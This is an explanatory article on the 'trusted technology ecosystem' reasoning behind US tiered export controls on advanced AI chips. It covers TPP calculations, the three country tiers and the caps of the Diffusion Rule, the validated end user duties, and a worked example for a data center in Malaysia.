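# The "trusted technology ecosystem" argument for tiered US export controls on AI chips

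## What does the United States control, and why did partner countries come into it?

The "trusted technology ecosystem" argument is the case US officials made, in the last months of the Biden administration, for basing each country's access to advanced AI chips on how much the United States trusts it. Close allies would buy freely, most other countries would buy within limits, and countries under a US arms embargo would get none. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, put the idea into law in January 2025 with its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The dispute continues because the US government still has to decide which foreign buyers to trust, and critics doubt that sorting partners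 into tiers does much to keep chips, or their computing power, away from China.

### Chips, clusters and a number for computing power

Under US export law, an advanced AI chip is a data-center processor powerful enough to be controlled. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. The regulations list these chips mainly under classification 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

These processors multiply and add numbers, very fast and many at a time. Training an AI model means repeating that arithmetic over a huge body of data while the computer adjusts the model's internal values, called weights. The law firm guide Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One H100, running without pause at its rated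 speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would need some 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about four months, and longer in practice, since real clusters run below their rated speed. A few smuggled chips therefore matter much less than a steady flow into one data center, and a regulator who wants to limit training has to track the total number of chips.

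The unit for counting is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS adopted it in October 2023, after companies complained that the earlier measure relied on the word "operations", for which the industry had no consistent definition. The formula is:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

The factor of two is there because each step contains one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets normally count the two separately already, so a reader can simply take the advertised speed and multiply it by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, leaving aside a shortcut that skips zeros:

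$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

At 16 bits the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, and 989 × 16 gives the same TPP of about 15,800. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. TPP adds up across chips, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s has a TPP of about 15.8 million.

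### Licenses, exceptions and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that foreign factories make many of these chips using American software, technology or tools. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS jurisdiction over specified foreign-made goods because of that reliance, so a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in the Gulf can need American permission.

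To get that permission, called a license, a seller applies to BIS, describes the goods, the destination and the buyer, and waits for a decision. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that a seller may use without applying if the shipment meets the conditions. One exception from October 2023, for less powerful chips, let a seller ship to China if it notified BIS and the government did not object within 25 days.

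Where no exception applies, the seller needs a license, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has announced for that type of sale. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to agree. A presumption of approval reverses that default. Case-by-case review favors neither outcome, so it is considerably milder than a presumption of denial. In January 2026, the BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

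Which policy applies depends largely on the destination, which BIS classifies using lettered country groups that it also applies to many other goods. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Macau, a Chinese territory that the regulations list separately, gets the same treatment for chips, and D:5 and Macau together are the restricted countries. Group D:1 covers destinations that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other close partners. Because a country can belong to several groups, the chip rules cover countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6.

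### Diversion and remote access

A ban on selling chips to China can fail in two quite separate ways.

Diversion is the unauthorized movement of a controlled chip to a restricted country or buyer after a sale that looked lawful. For example, a company in Malaysia might order 500 H100s, saying they are for its own data center, then resell and ship them to a buyer in Shenzhen without the license the law requires.

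Remote access lets a company use chips that stay in another country. For example, a company in Beijing can rent 500 H100s in Malaysia, send its data over the network and get a trained model back. For years BIS largely did not restrict this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providers of computing capacity fell outside the export rules because they ship no goods, software or technology to the user. Companies from restricted countries made use of this, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions capacity they rented in Southeast Asian data centers.

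Resale and rental require different checks. An inspector who visits the Malaysian data center and counts the machines can discover the resale, because the racks will be empty. The inspector can't detect the rental by counting machines, and would need the customer list and some way of knowing who owns the customers.

### From China to third countries

Partner countries had only a small part in the first controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications" (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). It required licenses for the chips and some of the equipment used to make them. Officials feared that China would use the computing power to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan military operations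 and monitor its own population.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to close the gap left by screening buyers one at a time. China pursues a policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. When companies objected to the damage to ordinary trade, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that this policy had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian ends. If a sale to a harmless-looking Chinese firm may end up serving the army, checking the firm does not help much, and a control on the whole country starts to look safer. A similar argument was later made about doubtful buyers in third countries.

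In October 2023, BIS revised its 2022 controls, partly to close technical gaps that had become clear over the first year. Chips below the original thresholds had turned out to be nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. BIS dropped a test based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) notes that the density test was meant to stop buyers from simply combining a larger number of smaller chips. A data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now fell under the strictest control if its performance density was high enough.

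BIS also wrote that it wanted to impair the channels that diverted chips through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". So it extended the license requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to all of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except the allies among them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries under this regime, and Mondaq's legal summary *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) places most of the Middle East among them. On paper, the requirement was mild for the newly covered countries, since BIS would generally presume approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a restricted country. The requirement let BIS review each large buyer before the chips left, which it could not do when such sales needed no license.

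BIS introduced the headquarters test in response to another finding, that Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. This differs from diversion in the plain sense, because the chips never go to China, and from rental, because the Chinese company owns the machines. Under the test, a subsidiary of a Chinese parent needed a license wherever it was located.

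The rules left two gaps. BIS only asked cloud companies for comments on rented computing power, including on whether it should make them verify their customers. And the country groups, which reflect concerns about arms and missiles, matched the trade in servers poorly. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were outside the license requirement until November 2026, when BIS added them, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion.

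The next step had a different motive, which was to reduce the paperwork for sales that Washington was happy to allow. American companies had been applying for licenses case by case to sell to some 40 countries. In September 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers. Under this program, BIS approves a company in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a license for each delivery. The program already existed for companies in India and China. The new branch covered data centers in countries where the chips needed a license, except those under arms embargoes. The rule, in the Federal Register (2024), describes the aim as cultivating "trusted ecosystems" for the responsible use of these chips.

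Approval asked a lot of an operator. The application had to contain:

- a list of current and potential customers, and any business ties to parties on US sanctions and export blacklists;
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access, and an estimate of how much computing power each use would need;
- a plan for keeping prohibited suppliers and their technology out of the data center.

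A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the file and considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use. The official texts differ slightly on these assurances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) says the program "may include" them, while the rule told interested companies that their national government would need to approach Washington to make them. On the stricter reading, a company could qualify only with the backing of a government that Washington trusted.

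Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year and could move chips only between their own approved sites. BIS could add other conditions, including inspections by US officials and a limit on how much computing power the operator sold to companies or countries of concern. The program could therefore address both diversion and remote access in a single agreement, when the general rules still barely covered rental. But it bound only operators that applied, and a reseller planning to divert chips had no reason to apply and disclose its customers. Even an honest operator had little to gain from applying if its country was outside the license requirement.

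Arnold & Porter identify this as the opening that the Diffusion Rule was meant to close: earlier rules left many destinations uncontrolled, and chips could reach China through them. BIS responded in January 2025 by making the license requirement worldwide and grading countries by how easily their buyers could satisfy it. The main steps, from the first controls to the end of that attempt, were these:

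- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the chip controls to some 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country.
- September 2024: BIS opens the Validated End User program to data centers.
- January to May 2025: BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration drops it two days before companies had to comply, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. The earlier controls stay in force.
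- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and puts controls on remote access, while keeping the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for these chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

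## What did officials mean by a "trusted technology ecosystem"?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying the policy would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world". She had told reporters the day before that such an ecosystem was the goal of the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025). Neither she nor BIS defined the phrase in the press release, so the best guide to its meaning is what she and her colleagues said they wanted to achieve.

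Raimondo wanted to keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries and share its benefits with partner countries. She told reporters that the "focus is on the frontier", meaning the most capable models at any given time, according to Stoddart (2025), in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the White House wrote that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run on "American rails", meaning US technology. It also wanted foreign governments and AI companies to adopt "security and trust standards" as they built up their own industries. The Lexington Institute's *Biden's Parting Shot on AI* quotes Biden warning against offshoring AI "as we once did with computer chips".

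National security adviser Jake Sullivan listed three aims in his part of the press release: keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, spread American AI globally, and counter circumvention of the export controls. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, spoke of "responsible diffusion", and his colleague Matthew Borman promised paths for "trusted partners" to use the technology for civilian benefit. In an interview that day, reported in Bloomberg News's *Biden Aide: Trump Likely to Maintain New AI Chip Controls*, Sullivan named only two core objectives, American leadership at the frontier and a world that builds its AI on US rather than Chinese technology. He did not list countering circumvention, perhaps because he saw it as a means to the other two.

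### The Microsoft–G42 arrangement

By then the administration had already tried the idea on G42, a large technology firm in the United Arab Emirates. BIS had extended its chip controls to the UAE and other countries in October 2023 because of worries about Chinese use of data centers abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). The license requirement gave Washington leverage.

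After months of negotiation, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and took Microsoft as a partner. In exchange, it got access to Nvidia chips. Carnegie reports that Microsoft and the administration both considered the deal an important achievement because it drew a country with close ties to China toward the United States and committed it to security practices overseen by a major American company.

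Most of those involved also found the process frustrating, and officials concluded that they could not repeat it country by country. They wanted standard terms that a company could meet once, instead of a new negotiation for each large order. American cloud providers would decide who could use the chips in most of the world, and vetted local firms such as G42 could take on a similar role. The Diffusion Rule turned that plan into law through the validated end user program.

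G42 was a favorable case, however. It had money and badly wanted the best chips, and senior officials gave it months of attention. Under the rule, BIS would have offered comparable terms to companies in well over a hundred countries, with far less attention for each.

### The argument, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its fullest reasoning in the preamble, the explanatory text before the regulations in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Together, the preamble and the statements of January 13 contain an argument with five premises.

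1. Large clusters of advanced chips confer strategic power. BIS cited a US intelligence assessment from February 2024, which held that AI could support advanced military applications and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and assist mass surveillance. It tied these dangers to hardware by pointing out that leading developers had raised the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and planned far larger clusters by 2030. For China, BIS had treated even small numbers of chips as a threat, because the armed forces could use them directly. Elsewhere it now worried about quantities large enough to train the most advanced models. The assumption is that size stays decisive. BIS itself attributed progress only "partly" to more computing power and data, and it exempted models whose developers publish the weights. If better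 algorithms or a freely published model narrow the gap, owning the largest cluster is worth less.

2. Controls on China alone leak through third countries. Here BIS relied on "credible open-source reporting" of Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries. The reporting shows that the route existed, which is different from showing how many chips went through it. Since the headquarters test already covered such subsidiaries, the remaining problem was largely one of buyers who hid their owners or ignored the law. BIS argued that a worldwide license requirement would let it see where chips went, who used them and for what. Officials assumed that this would expose concealed buyers as well as honest ones.

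3. Partners want US chips enough to accept conditions. G42 was the best evidence, and there was plenty of demand behind it. The New York Times' *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (2025) describes governments, particularly in the Middle East, pouring money into enormous data centers. Officials also believed that these buyers had nowhere else to go. They told themselves, in Carnegie's account, that China would export few cutting-edge AI chips while it could not meet its own needs, and Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data center abroad with its advanced chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, calls the resulting position a "point of leverage". It depends on how long the Chinese shortage lasts, which no official could know.

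4. Conditions can make a buyer trustworthy. BIS offered a demanding set of requirements as its evidence. Besides checks on staff and suppliers like those in the 2024 program, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists ownership security, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data. A track record would have been better evidence, but the program had been open to data centers for little more than three months. Many of the requirements also guard against outsiders who break in. Whether the owner stays honest depends on audits and on its fear of losing future chips, and that fear does nothing to recover the chips it already has.

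5. A network of such buyers preserves both security and market share. Officials supported this mainly by pointing to incentives. Companies without trusted status would share a limited national supply, and BIS expected the limit to push them to qualify. Governments could double that supply by aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with Washington's, the White House explained. All this assumes that buyers respond by joining, when they might also wait, make do with fewer chips or look for another seller. It assumes too that BIS can vet applicants quickly. Carnegie, which considered much of the rule's conceptual basis sound, warned that it would need competent administration to avoid excessive delays.

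Officials could point to Chinese purchases through subsidiaries and to a Gulf company that gave up its Chinese ties to get chips. They had little evidence beyond the rule's design that vetted companies would remain reliable for years, or that enough of them would join to form an ecosystem.

### Where the three aims pull apart

The rule would have limited where American companies could put their own chips, which suggests that officials cared about more than diversion. A company with the highest trusted status would have had to keep at least half its controlled chips in the United States, and could have placed no more than 7 percent in any one country outside a circle of close allies that included Germany but not Poland. Yet chips are hardly more likely to reach China from a Microsoft data center in Warsaw than from one in Berlin. These limits make sense as a way to keep frontier training in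 the United States. The New York Times described the broader goal as making allied countries the "location of choice" for the world's largest data centers.

The preamble also contains a safety argument for this. BIS called its approach "staged, responsible diffusion". Keeping the largest clusters and most advanced weights in a few places would give governments and developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and work on safeguards before the same capabilities spread. This argument would hold even if every foreign buyer were honest, but it isn't a reason to prefer American chips to anyone else's.

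Selling more chips abroad also makes them harder to keep secure. BIS acknowledged that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, to any destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a validated company in an allied country with strong export controls. Every large sale that spreads the use of American technology therefore adds some security risk. Officials could accept that risk where they thought the benefit was larger, but they could not claim that the two aims never conflicted.

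Officials reconciled these aims mainly by separating the use of AI from possession of the hardware. BIS placed no new restrictions on access to models through applications or APIs, so a hospital in Nairobi could keep using a frontier model running in Virginia. It also exempted modest chip orders from licensing. American technology could then spread widely as a service and in smaller clusters, while the biggest clusters stayed in a few countries.

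This bargain is reasonable for a government that mainly wants the services, but it offers much less to one that wants to train frontier models domestically, because that government would be expected to remain a customer. Carnegie warned that other countries might see the rule as an attempt to entrench the dominance of American technology companies.

Keeping training at home could weaken American leadership if the country ran short of electricity. BIS concluded that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, and Tantum Collins argued that without more generating capacity at home, American AI firms would feel pressure to outsource development. An export rule can forbid some of that outsourcing but cannot supply the power, so Carnegie thought the rule made sense only alongside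 reforms to energy policy and data center permitting.

Officials knew they were making compromises. Sullivan told Bloomberg News that the administration had held "internal debates" about how to calibrate the rule, and said he would be surprised if the next administration decided it did not need the rule at all.

### Trusted in what sense?

Officials used "trusted" to mean that a partner sided with US policy, that its data centers were secure, or that its government enforced export controls. The mix of meanings depended on whether officials were judging a country or a company.

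In the preamble, BIS applies two tests to countries. The government must have measures to prevent diversion, and the country must have an ecosystem that encourages firms to use advanced AI for the "common national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States and its partners. BIS judged that 18 foreign partners passed both.

The list is hard to explain by alliances alone. It left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, India and Singapore, but included Ireland, which does not belong to NATO. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington believed that the excluded governments had not yet adopted controls on AI chips and computing power like its own and those of its closest partners. That explains a good deal, but Spain and Portugal apply the same European Union regulation to exports with both civilian and military uses, and only Spain made the list.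 Differences in national enforcement might account for this, as might the alignment test, which is loose enough to justify almost any choice. Carnegie noted that the favored group combined close intelligence and NATO allies with countries that matter to the AI supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

Companies based in those 18 places received the same trusted status as their governments. A buyer there could obtain chips by signing a promise, whose wording appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulations. The buyer agreed not to pass the chips to companies based outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. The promise covered outsiders generally, including those from friendly countries, so a German cloud provider would have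 needed permission to rent frontier-scale capacity to a Polish developer, just as it would for a Chinese one.

Location alone was not enough to earn that standing. If a Polish company opened a data center in Berlin, the data center could not use the exception for close allies because its parent was Polish. The company could instead seek individual approval, which depended much more on technical security. Approval also had political conditions. Carnegie reports that applicants had to give assurances that they would not use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through large-scale surveillance.

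G42 had met such conditions by cutting its Chinese ties and accepting American supervision. Under the rule, it could have applied for national validated status, which allowed much more computing power than an ordinary buyer in the Emirates could get. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the limits for that status at clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected frontier training to need. The higher, universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 favored partners, so G42 could not have qualified however secure it made its data centers.

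## How did the three tiers work?

The Diffusion Rule would have required a license for any sale of an advanced AI chip, to any country, unless an exception applied. Some exceptions were broader than others, and the buyer's location and corporate parent determined how easily the sale could go ahead. Companies never had to comply, because BIS announced in May 2025 that its officials were not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

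### One requirement for the whole world

Until January 2025, a company in Kuala Lumpur could buy H100s without an American license, provided it had no parent in a restricted country. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to every country by replacing the list of country groups with the word "worldwide". It made the same change in the foreign direct product rule, so chips made in Taiwan needed permission whether they were going to Malaysia or Canada.

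The worldwide license requirement applied only to chips under the strictest 2023 control, such as the H100. Less powerful controlled chips still needed a license only for the countries covered since 2023. BIS also widened an existing exception so that chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers could go to most of the world without a license.

### Who belonged to which tier

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and four Nordic countries (Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the group could buy any number of chips for use there without a license. It first had to sign the promise about resale and rental, but only once. The seller had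 to send the signed promise to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. BIS left the strict rules for them unchanged, including the presumption of denial, which also applied to their companies abroad. BIS later advised exporters to keep seeking licenses for sales to those companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

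Tier 2 covered every country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3. BIS set no criteria for it, so it included countries with very different relations with Washington and records on export control, such as Poland, Israel, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

### The routes open to a tier 2 buyer

A buyer in a tier 2 country could place a small order, apply for a license under the country cap, or seek validated status. Companies from tier 1 countries that wanted to build in tier 2 countries had a separate status. The table gives the limits in H100s, at a TPP of 15,800 each.

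| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Counted against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
| License under the country cap | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion per country | up to 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million, rising to 5.064 billion, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
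| Universal validated end user (tier 1 firms only) | 7% of the firm's own computing power per country | depends on the firm | No, by BIS's method of counting |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* set out an exception for small orders. An annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a group with ten subsidiaries had one allowance. Purchases from all sellers counted toward the limit. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country.

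The buyer certified that it was still under the limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days after the shipment. BIS required advance notice only for shipments with a TPP of 3.2 million, about 200 H100s. It would therefore have learned of many smaller orders after the chips had left. A buyer who concealed common ownership could also have claimed several allowances. BIS accepted the risk because the quantities were "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". At their rated speed, 1,700 H100s would need nearly two years to perform 10^26 operations.

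Larger orders required a license and counted toward the country cap. The cap was 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined, and it was the same for every tier 2 country, from Iceland to India. BIS would presume approval until its licenses for a country reached the cap, then deny further applications. Each application had to include a purchase order or a similarly firm contract, and licenses would generally last one year, so a company could not easily reserve part of the cap for a data center it might never build. BIS planned to publish running totals so that buyers could see how much of the cap was left.

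A government could get the cap raised by up to 100 percent if it gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had done so, but it was empty when the rule came out.

National status allowed far more chips. An approved company could have a cumulative total of about 40,000 H100s installed in a country in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 100,000 by the last quarter of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 from the start of 2027. BIS stated that these chips did not count toward the country cap and that several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance. The country cap therefore limited only buyers who had not qualified for more favorable treatment, not the total number of chips in a country.

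Universal status let a tier 1 company build data centers in any country outside tier 3 under a single approval. In return, the company accepted limits on where it put its computing power, which BIS measured by adding up the TPP of every advanced AI chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries:

- It could put no more than 25 percent outside tier 1, which left at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 partners.
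- It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside tier 1, so it would need at least four such countries to use the full 25 percent.
- If it was American, it could put no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

These percentages could not have limited every American company. A tier 1 firm without universal status could still apply for ordinary licenses, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reads the rule as presuming approval of those applications, even for chips going to a tier 2 country. The rule is less clear about whether those chips would have counted toward the host country's cap. The preamble applies the cap to companies based outside tier 1, but the regulation has BIS count everything licensed to the destination.

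Another exception, for the supply chain, let private companies outside the restricted countries receive chips for developing, manufacturing or storing controlled products. These chips did not count toward the cap. The companies had to keep a record of chips entering and leaving each facility and update it at least every six months, but BIS did not require them to submit it.

### What a trusted company had to promise

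The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the duties of validated companies in 19 numbered paragraphs, most of which applied to both kinds of status. National status also required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status. A Malaysian company could meet every technical standard and still fail to qualify for national status because its government had not signed such an arrangement.

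The main duties were these:

- Physical security: guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, no windows in the server core, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
- Cybersecurity: compliance with FedRAMP High and additional controls, which an accredited outside assessor had to certify every year.
- Staff: no unescorted access for anyone who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service of a restricted country, and extra checks on people who had worked for companies based there.
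- Ownership: freedom from control or influence by restricted countries, and disclosure of their investors' stakes and loans, apart from very small holdings in certain listed companies.
- Supply chain: no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in restricted countries, or on equipment that the US telecommunications regulator lists as a security risk.
- Shipping and disposal: a documented chain of custody for chips in transit, an inventory on arrival, a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft or loss, and verifiable disposal of old chips.
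- Reporting: a count of chips by facility every February and August, including those lost, damaged, moved or resold, with records kept for five years and open to BIS audits.

A validated company had to give human rights assurances. Even if it was not American, it also had to follow American rules on outbound investment, which restrict the funding of certain Chinese technology.

The limits on training mattered most to companies that wanted to develop their own models. A validated company needed permission from BIS to train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold outside tier 1, or to rent computing power to a customer based outside tier 1 for training one. It could fine-tune such a model without permission if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. Companies could rent out chips for running finished models, and BIS wrote that it would restrict this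 only if it placed equivalent limits on computing power in the United States.

Applicants also had to explain how they would keep these promises. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations, they had to describe their security and supply plans, as in the 2024 program, along with a compliance training program and, for cloud providers, a process for managing customers' identities and access. Operators approved under the 2024 program already had to report what each customer did with the chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*.

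BIS clarified that when several companies shared a data center, the owner of the chips had to file the application. If another company operated the chips, both companies needed validated status.

Universal companies also had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries under their status. BIS could respond by adding conditions or requiring a license. A company that broke its promises could lose its status in one country or everywhere, and access to future chips.

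### The control on model weights

BIS also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, because a thief could copy leaked weights endlessly. The control covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including foreign models trained on chips under US jurisdiction. BIS would by default deny licenses for recipients based outside tier 1. Companies based in tier 1 could store such weights without a license anywhere outside tier 3 if the facility met the security standards for trusted data centers, which would become binding in January 2026. BIS exempted all published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved. Developers could also further train a published model without bringing it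 under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the threshold for matching the best published model, whichever was higher.

### A worked example in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign parent wants 30,000 H100s for a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Its order has a combined TPP of:

$$30{,}000 \times 15{,}800 = 474{,}000{,}000$$

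Small orders won't get it there, since at 1,700 chips a year the company would be waiting until the 2040s. It can apply for a license instead, and its order would take up a large share of Malaysia's cap:

$$\frac{474{,}000{,}000}{790{,}000{,}000} = 60\%$$

If none of Malaysia's 50,000-chip cap has been used, BIS presumes approval of the order for 30,000 H100s. All other Malaysian buyers without validated status must then share the remaining 20,000 until the end of 2027, apart from small orders, which don't count toward the cap. If Malaysia has given assurances and BIS has doubled the cap, the order uses 30 percent of it. If earlier buyers have already used half of an undoubled cap, only 25,000 of the 30,000 chips fit.

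The applicant submits its purchase order and accepts whatever conditions BIS attaches to the license, but it does not automatically take on the 19 paragraphs of duties. This is the obvious route for a company that wants one large data center and applies early.

A company that expects to grow would do better with national status. The same 30,000 chips would use about 75 percent of the allowance for the first quarter of 2025 but less than 10 percent of the 2027 allowance, and they would not count against Malaysia's cap. To qualify, the company must replace any Chinese networking equipment, let BIS inspect its records and site, report its chips twice a year and accept the limits on training. Malaysia must also reach an arrangement with the US government.

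That limit on training would be a sacrifice, because the company would own enough hardware to train a model above the threshold but would have promised not to do so in Malaysia without permission. At their rated speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days, though real clusters would take longer.

Now suppose an American cloud company that owns one million H100s wants to build next door. It would use universal status. Its total TPP is 15.8 billion, and 7 percent of that is:

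$$0.07 \times 15{,}800{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}106{,}000{,}000$$

The company can move 70,000 of its million H100s from its existing data centers to a single tier 2 country. If it buys new chips instead, it can install about 75,000 there, because the new chips also increase its total. It can place 250,000 of its million chips across all tier 2 countries. It must keep at least 750,000 in tier 1, including at least 500,000 in the United States.

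The American company's chips don't use up Malaysia's cap, because BIS would count only chips it had licensed, and a company with universal validated status doesn't need a license for each shipment. The company promises to meet the security and reporting duties, stay within its percentage limits and give BIS 180 days' notice of the new site. It also can't train the most advanced closed models there without BIS's agreement. If it wants its Malaysian neighbor to operate the machines, the neighbor needs validated status too.

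Together, the two sites would hold at least 100,000 H100s, twice Malaysia's basic cap. Yet officially, 60 percent of the cap would be used, or none of it if the Malaysian company had national status. An American company could also place more chips in Malaysia under its 7 percent limit than all the country's unvalidated buyers could license in three years.

A Malaysian developer could find it easier to rent computing power from the American site than to import chips. The developer could run models there and train smaller ones, but would need BIS's permission to train a closed model above the threshold because it is based outside tier 1.

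### Which parts were meant to stop diversion?

The most basic function of the worldwide license requirement was to show BIS who was buying chips. Purchase orders and buyers' certificates would have given investigators names, quantities and addresses to compare. The accuracy of this information would still have depended on buyers telling the truth, at least until someone checked it.

The country cap looks weak as direct protection against diversion. Anyone who diverted a country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s to one place could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks at the chips' rated speed. A uniform cap also makes little sense as a measure of risk, because it allows a country with poor customs enforcement as many chips as one with excellent enforcement. The cap's more important purpose seems to have been to push buyers toward validated status, where they would be supervised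 much more closely.

Trusted companies' duties included the strongest measures against diversion. A chain of custody tracked chips in transit, when they are easiest to steal. After delivery, the count by facility and the audits let BIS check whether the chips were still there. The ownership rules made it harder for a Chinese buyer to hide behind a local company. FedRAMP High did less to prevent resale but was important if an American developer wanted to store its best model at the facility.

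Other parts, such as the percentage limits on universal companies, mostly served American leadership or market share. The allowances for national status followed the expected growth of training clusters, which has no obvious connection to opportunities for smuggling. The ban on dependence on Chinese AI chips also helped American suppliers, although BIS could defend it as a security measure. The control on model weights served several purposes, since a rival that stole a model would get the result of the training without needing the chips.

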